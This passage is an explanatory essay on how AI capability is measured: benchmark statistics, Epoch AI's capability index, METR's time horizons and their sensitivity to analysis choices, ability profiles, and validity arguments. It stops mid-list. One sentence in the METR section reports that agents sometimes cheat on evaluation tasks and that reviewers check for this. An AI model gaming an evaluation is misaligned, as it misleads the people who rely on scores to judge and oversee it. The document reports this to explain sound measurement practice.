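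*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. A handful of components explained much of the variation in scores. Within some families of models, the components also rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. An analyst can therefore estimate a planned model's components from its training computation, and then estimate its benchmark scores from those components.

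Ho and colleagues developed a method that needs no assumption about computation. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. The method treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A shallow slope means the benchmark contains both easy and hard tasks, so scores rise gradually as models improve.

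Models that have taken different benchmarks can be compared if another model has taken both. Suppose both slopes are 1, and one model scores 88% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B. The 88% puts its capability about 2 units above A's difficulty, and the 50% puts it at B's difficulty, so B is about 2 units harder than A. A second model has taken only A and scores 50%, which puts its capability at A's difficulty. A third has taken only B and scores 27%, which puts it about 1 unit below B's difficulty and so about 1 unit above the second model. The third model should therefore score about 73% on A.

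Ho and colleagues did this for all the models at once, as follows:

1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
3. A computer adjusted these numbers to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.
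4. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old set of sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without this step, shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount would fit equally well.

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. The basic formula doesn't set a minimum score for guessing, although Ho and colleagues note that random guessing would average 25% on a four-option test.

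### What an index value predicts

The number has meaning only in comparison with other models' numbers. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 126, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed it at 167 in September 2026. The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is slightly smaller than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

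Epoch AI uses a benchmark's curve to convert an index value into an expected score on that benchmark, with a 90% interval. The prediction can be far off. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Grok 3 and one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an index of 138.07. They scored 4% and 5% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, Grok 3 scored 56% and Claude 36%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

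Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues had fitted the curves to these same scores, which is easier than predicting new ones. A harder test used the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both figures, then checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond scores alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining tests helps, but weaker evidence for a common ability, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two measures of progress will rise together.

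The index is also limited by its data. Developers report some of the scores and may choose flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. Because the method uses only benchmark totals, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any new answers from the models.

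Readers should also check what the error bars mean. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues set each bar by moving one model's capability away from its best-fitting value until the overall misfit grew by 5%. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it has no stated probability of containing the true value. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports bootstrap intervals for the current index. Neither kind of bar accounts for the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to describe a model's ability. A model's value also shifts slightly whenever Epoch AI adds results, even if the model has no new scores.

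### Test information and saturation

Item response theory also gives the precision of an ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, the information from one item is:

information = a² × P(right) × (1 − P(right))

Each item adds information about the model's ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. One such item gives as much information as about 13 equally discriminating items that the model gets right 98% of the time.

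Suppose again that the 200 science questions all have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, and ignore guessing. At a score of 75%, the standard error of the ability is 0.16. For a later model that scores 98%, it rises to 0.51, even though the standard error of the score falls from 3.1 percentage points to 1.0. Near the maximum score, an evaluator can therefore be much more certain of a model's score than of its ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Estimates are also uncertain when scores are near the minimum. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet scored well on them.

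If some items are far more informative than others, an evaluator can learn a lot from a few well-chosen ones. Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 AI models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. Using 55 of the models, they fitted a statistical model with one ability that affects every item and several narrower ones. They then tested each of the other ten on items from some of the tasks, with a program repeatedly picking the item expected to improve the predictions most. After 16 items, the program predicted the AI model's scores on 112 tasks it had not taken with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models. Sampling 16 items at random from a single task would give a standard error of up to 12.5 points on that task and no estimate for the others.

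Some questions require far longer inputs and answers than others, so the amount of processing depends on more than the number of items. When the program also accounted for expected length, it reached the same accuracy with 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of 141,000.

This is the strongest result for the latent-ability view, but the 112 tasks were new only to the ten models. The other 55 models had already attempted them, and the difficulty estimates came from their answers. A task that no model has attempted would have no difficulty estimate to put into the formula. The main analysis also left out models that write long reasoning before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

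### Precision across the ability range

On a scale fitted to 4,605 scores for 782 models, Zhu found that the most capable models were measured more precisely than the least capable. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth. Zhu had expected the opposite, since saturation should make the best models the hardest to measure. Leading models were measured more precisely because developers and leaderboards test them on many benchmarks, including new and difficult ones, while older and weaker models may have only a few scores. A well-tested frontier model can therefore have a precise position on a combined scale even when several of the scale's benchmarks are saturated.

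Precision in this sense depends on the benchmarks working the same way for every model. Ten benchmarks linked the older and newer parts of Zhu's scale, and Zhu could check nine of them to see whether they worked differently for models released in different years. Six did, in a pattern consistent with contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original ranking.

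The distances between models were less certain than their order. Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast the price of AI fell at a constant level of capability. When the capability estimates were treated as exact, the price fell by about 59% a year with all ten linking benchmarks and by about 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in those estimates, the figures were about 40% and 29%, and the difference could have been due to chance. A reader can reasonably trust a scale like this to rank models but doubt Epoch AI's description of its index as linear, which requires equal steps on the index to mean equal gains.

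Zhu's scale also agreed well with the Epoch Capabilities Index (rank correlation 0.93), but Zhu gives this little weight because almost any competent measure would pass such a check. A stricter check compared the scale with abilities estimated from individual questions within five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's position on the scale is almost no help in judging how well it plays chess.

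### Getting more from a saturated benchmark

When every leading model answers an item correctly, their scores on it no longer distinguish them, but how they reached the answer still might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, it selected the items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and kept only the transcripts of correct answers. It then measured each new model's ability by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder items, and tried to predict that ability from the transcripts.

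The most successful method had a language model compare transcripts from a new model with transcripts from an earlier model of known ability, one pair at a time. Its average squared error was 0.26 for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, so a typical prediction was off by about half a unit of ability. The baseline, which assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones, had an error 5.3 times as large. This baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. A baseline that assumed half a year of ordinary progress would have been harder to beat. Methods based on features such as transcript length did not do significantly better than the baseline that was tested.

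The comparisons were less reliable in mathematics and science, where they failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases between early 2024 and early 2026. One failure came in early 2025, the first half-year in which the new models included reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method underestimated these models because it estimated ability using patterns from models that solved problems differently.

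## Capability as the difficulty a model can handle

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from how AI models do on it, so a model's estimated ability can change when the analyst adds other models. In the high jump, officials measure the height of the bar before anyone jumps, so the measurement doesn't depend on the jumpers' results. Some evaluators want a similar scale for AI. They set the difficulty of each task without looking at any model's results, and define a model's capability as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen level.

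A capability defined this way doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks in a test. Adding 100 very hard questions to the science exam would lower the model's score of 75%, but it wouldn't change the difficulty at which the model starts to fail. The result can also be in units people understand, such as hours of skilled work.

### From success rates to a capability level

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a simple version of the method. Irregular sorts tasks into difficulty levels, runs the model several times on each task and plots the share of successful attempts at each level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls through a middle range and ends near zero. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and takes the model's capability to be the difficulty level at which the curve crosses that rate.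 Irregular accepts that a single number loses detail, but points out that people making decisions often need one.

The choice of rate can change which model looks more capable. Suppose experts had sorted the 200 science questions into five levels of 40 before any model took them, and two models then got 150 right each:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 85% | 65% | 30% |
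| Model B | 90% | 82.5% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |

If we join the points with straight lines, model A's curve crosses 80% at about level 3.3 and model B's at about level 2.3. At 65%, the levels are 4.0 for model A and 4.3 for model B. The higher rate suits someone who has to rely on every answer, and model A is better at that rate. A low rate suits tests of dangerous abilities, because a person who can keep trying needs only one success. But the rate has to be above what a model could get by guessing, which is about 25% on these four-option questions, so a rate of 10% would not work here.

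Irregular takes the difficulty levels as given. Evaluators need a common measure of difficulty to compare many kinds of task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the time a skilled person needs to complete each task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon measures difficulty and doesn't show how long a model can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

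METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains how METR gets the human times. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If nobody has completed a task, researchers usually estimate the time.

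Each agent attempts each task several times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated, and the way METR scores those runs affects the horizon. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles that of item response theory, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

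METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, so one model's horizon doesn't depend on another's results. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a task that belongs to no family.

With h and β, the evaluator can calculate the horizon at any success rate p:

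horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the expression in brackets is 1, so the horizon is simply h. At 80% the expression is a quarter.

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The shorter horizon is 0.093 times the longer one, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 0.093. This gives a slope β of about 0.58 with natural logarithms, or about 0.4 per doubling of task length, so each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third. The odds are four to one at 27 minutes, one to one at 4 hours 49 minutes, and two to three, or 40%, at 9 hours 38 minutes.

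The same curve gives a horizon of about 7 seconds at 99% and about 200 hours at 10%, the rate Irregular mentions. The 200-hour figure is an extrapolation, because even the larger suite that METR adopted in January 2026 had no task over 30 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator could not have worked out which tasks were in which group from human time alone.

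An evaluator also can't calculate a horizon from one score on tasks of similar length. If each of the 200 science questions takes an expert half an hour, the score of 75% gives one point on the curve but not its slope. If we ignore guessing, a slope of 0.4 per doubling would give a 50% horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes, and a slope of 0.8 would give about 1 hour 20 minutes.

METR calculates a 95% interval for each horizon by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and fits a new curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. The upper end was so high because few tasks were long enough to show where the model would usually fail.

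### The horizons so far

METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times. METR also recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
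| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and left Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, few results show where its curve drops to 50%, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

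In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

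### How far to trust the numbers

One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate the precision of the horizons. In March, METR (2026) tested how much the horizons depend on the analysis, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was nearest to the upper limit of the suite. In one test, it changed the results so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones.

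This happened because the real model had occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no chance, so the fitted curve has to be shallow, which means it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

Failures on long tasks can distort the curve in the other direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet originally had a horizon of 59 minutes despite succeeding on roughly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. Its failure on every two-to-four-hour task pulled the curve down. The original suite had only 14 samples between one and four hours, so a few tasks had a large effect.

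For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that reasonable alternative curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used one slope for all AI models. That would be a sensible choice, but it would make each model's horizon depend partly on the others' results. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done unusually well on a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

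Most of these changes stayed within the published intervals, which often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The rate of growth is less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the human times, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But when METR adopted the larger task suite, with a slightly different set of models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The data therefore support rapid exponential growth on this kind of task more firmly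 than they support any particular doubling time or horizon.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for a model

METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. One problem is that the times are uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates. METR calculated that correcting for this might reduce Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though it was very unsure of the figure.

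METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections change the horizons in opposite directions, so nobody can say with confidence whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

METR's time horizons also depend on whom it times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR acknowledges that its testers lack the background knowledge of someone working on a familiar project, so it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time. If METR had timed such people, it would have given the same AI models shorter horizons.

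Human completion times would be an uneven scale of difficulty even if they were measured exactly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

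Fithian used a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI, and the resulting horizons predicted held-out results better than METR's did. But the conversion is based on the results of AI models, so the scale loses some of the independence that was the reason for using human time. That loss seems acceptable for forecasting how a model will do on new tasks, but less clearly so for a scale that should keep its meaning as new kinds of model appear.

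### Inferring several abilities from which tasks fail

A single scale also can't show why a model failed. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight, remember which wall it is behind and find a way there. If it fails, it could be missing any of these abilities. If it succeeds on other tasks that require difficult navigation and a good memory, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

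To make such inferences systematically, the researchers describe each task by its features and write a formula that links the features and the agent's abilities to its chance of success. They first applied this to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. In simplified form, the formula is:

P(success) = sigmoid(navigation ability − distance) × sigmoid(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

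The full version also accounts for rewards behind the agent, a preference for turning left or right, and noise. The two parts multiply because good navigation can't make up for poor eyesight. If an agent has a 90% chance of reaching a reward at a given distance and a 50% chance of seeing a reward of a given size, its chance of success is 45%.

A program starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the results. It infers low navigation ability if an agent fails whenever rewards are far away, whatever their size, and low visual ability if the agent misses small rewards at any distance. The program needs only one agent's results, as long as the tasks vary enough to separate the possible causes of failure.

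Burden and colleagues used 69 tasks to estimate the abilities of 68 agents that had entered the competition. One agent, with a success rate of 54%, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so 69 tasks were evidently too few for a precise estimate. The researchers then held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the agents' results on them. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the formula predicted these results better than the agent's average success rate did. Agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed had little variation in their results for the formula to explain.

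Nobody knows the true abilities of real agents, so the researchers split into two teams for a second test. One team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on tasks about hidden objects. The other team tried to infer the abilities from the results alone, and described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases. It was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent, but failed to spot agents that imitated an understanding of hidden objects, for instance by going to the place where the reward was last visible.

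Another invented agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The second team's formula had no term for the type of task, so it wrongly attributed the other failures to a lack of understanding and to trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the tasks without cups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimate of understanding hidden objects was 0.13 among the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the formula, and 0.28 among all 30. The method can therefore identify which of several listed causes is responsible for a failure, but it can mislead if the true cause isn't on the list. Writing a good list takes detailed knowledge of the tasks, which makes the method laborious to apply to thousands of varied questions.

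### Rating questions on general scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, reduced the effort of rating questions by having a language model do it. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are how much work the question involves and how unusual it is, which matters because models may have memorised common questions.

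Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a description and three example questions for each level. A false-belief test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, giving 289,944 ratings.

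The ratings show what a benchmark tests before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues found that one civil service exam, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also places considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill, so they could hardly distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

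To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers took the following steps:

1. For each level of the demand, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher. For level 4 in natural science, they removed any question with a 5 on another scale.
2. They calculated the model's success rate on the remaining questions at each level.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these rates, and took the ability to be the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

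Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of 3,785 natural science questions correctly, which gave it an estimated ability of 4.3. The researchers calculated that adding many copies of the level 5 questions would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't change when other models take the test. It does depend on the fitting procedure's assumption that every curve falls to zero at level 20. This assumption matters most for the strongest models, which still answer many of the hardest questions correctly and so have estimated abilities above 5, where there are hardly any questions to check the estimates against.

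Together, the 18 abilities form an ability profile. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on the model's size. Reasoning models did better in logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better in understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. For the model in the running example, a profile could show whether its 50 wrong answers came from gaps in scientific knowledge or from difficulty with calculations.

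### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

Comparing a profile with a question's demands gives a rough prediction. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, on each model's past results. It used the 19 numbers for each question to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly.

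They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's text. One was a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words. The other was a small Llama model that they had trained to predict success. To judge the programs, they calculated how often each would give a higher chance of success to a question that the AI model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

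| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings gave no advantage over the trained Llama on familiar tasks, although the program that used them trained in four seconds, compared with 300 hours for Llama. The ratings helped on new benchmarks, where the word summary was no better than guessing. The probabilities based on the ratings were also more accurate there, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama. An evaluator who knew only a model's average accuracy would have to give every question the same chance of success.

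The advantage was smallest for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings scored 0.71 and the trained Llama 0.70, although the probabilities from the demand ratings were still much more accurate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small advantage to a shortage of very hard questions, and propose adding a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. Until someone tests such rubrics, the evidence for the method is better for models of moderate ability than for frontier models.

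### Dependence on the rater

The demand scales depend on whoever does the rating rather than on other models' results. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, who rated a sample of questions and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers stress that no true ratings exist and that people aren't the final standard. The five people and GPT-4o could all be wrong in the same way about what makes a question hard for AI.

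Rating errors do no harm if they are the same for every question. If GPT-4o rated every question half a level too high, the models' measured abilities would also rise by half a level, and predictions for new questions would stay the same as long as GPT-4o rated those too. Errors that vary between subjects are worse. If GPT-4o overrated chemistry questions by a full level but rated physics correctly, a model tested mainly on chemistry would appear better at natural science than an equally capable one tested mainly on physics, and predictions based on its measured ability would be too optimistic about physics. Replacing GPT-4o with another rater partway through a series of tests could have a similar effect. The accurate predictions on new benchmarks suggest that such errors weren't large in the 20 benchmarks tested.

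Raters also have to decide what counts as difficulty. The scale for how much work a question involves rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so it is nearly the same as METR's measure. Zhou and colleagues call it "extraneous", because ten simple additions take longer than one but don't require more skill in arithmetic. METR therefore chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts, and would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Long tasks in its suite are typically like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another fault. For such tasks, length is a better guide to difficulty than it would be for an exam.

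### Test tasks are cleaner than work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and a program can usually score the result. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and success that is hard to score. METR acknowledges this difference and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work.

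Horizons also differ between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. METR expects the range across all economically valuable tasks to be far wider.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues, using data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI, that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This evidence counts against using a horizon from METR's suite to estimate how long a research project a model can complete. However, a few months of data from one company can't settle the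 long-term trend, and the tasks people choose to give an AI model aren't a random sample of their work.

METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks make a suite more realistic, but their difficulty is harder to measure by how long a person takes. A person fixing a program has finished when it works, whereas someone choosing a research direction can stop at almost any point, and others may disagree about whether the choice was good.

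## The score as one premise in an argument

Confidence intervals, ability estimates and time horizons all start from a record of which tasks a model got right. Validity researchers argue that no calculation on such a record can, by itself, establish that the model has a capability. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, point out that a studious scholar and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam, although the key is only a piece of paper. Any statistic calculated from their marks would be identical too. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as what happens when the questions change, and has to explain why that evidence matters.

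The 150 right answers in the science example raise a milder form of the same problem. We would expect them from a model that knows graduate science, but also from one that is good at ruling out wrong options. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that emeralds first examined after some future date will be blue. We can't use the evidence so far to choose between them, because they differ only about emeralds nobody has examined yet. In the same way, more four-option questions wouldn't separate knowledge from skill at elimination, but removing the options might.

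On this view, a score is one premise in an argument. Each claim needs its own argument, and the further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs.

### From validating tests to validating inferences

The idea comes from psychologists who wanted to measure traits that nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen et al.). The same test can support one inference and fail to support another, so it makes little sense to call the test itself valid.

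Cronbach and Meehl proposed giving an abstract trait its meaning through a "nomological network", a map of how the trait should relate to other traits and to things people can observe. A theory of scientific reasoning might predict that models with more of this ability design better experiments, and that their scores stay about the same when someone changes the numbers in a question. It might also predict that their scores are mostly unrelated to how many obscure facts they can recall. Each prediction that comes true supports both the theory and the test. When one fails, the researcher has to work out whether the theory or the test is wrong.

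Samuel Messick later extended validity to the use of scores. As Reynolds summarises his 1995 account, the relevant evidence includes the content of the questions, how test-takers reach their answers, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of relying on the scores. In 2013, Michael Kane set out a more practical form of this approach. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out the inferences that lead from the answers to the intended use, states the assumptions behind each inference, and looks for evidence on those assumptions.

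Suppose a laboratory wants the model in the example to check experimental protocols. The laboratory's argument might go from 150 right answers to success on new questions, then to success without answer options, then to finding errors in real protocols, and finally to letting the model do the checking. Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument can't make up for weakness in another.

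### The case against "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applied these concerns to the best-known AI benchmarks of the time. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He finds a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads back outside.

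Benchmarks began with narrower aims. From the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation shared data and a scoring procedure to compare methods on a practical task. Raji and colleagues argue that later researchers wrongly extended this practice to broad abilities such as "visual understanding". Their paper focuses on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks whose makers presented it as a test of general language understanding.

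GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and discarded some because of practical problems such as licensing and complex formats. The tasks they kept were all in English and involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. None tested pragmatics, the way context affects what a speaker means. ImageNet's creators took their categories from a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

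Averaging scores over such collections also produces a number that is hard to interpret, because the same accuracy can mean different things on different tasks. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%.

Raji and colleagues don't think larger benchmarks would help, because even a larger benchmark couldn't cover everything. They accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as analysing a model's errors and writing sets of test questions that systematically cover a problem.

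Part of this argument would also rule out well-established general claims in science, because all evidence is finite. A benchmark's finite size therefore can't be enough to disqualify it. The way people chose the tasks is a more serious fault. GLUE's makers didn't start from an account of what understanding language involves, so nobody could tell how much of language understanding the finished collection left out.

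### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues turn the validity view into a procedure that someone can apply to an existing benchmark. In outline, it has four steps:

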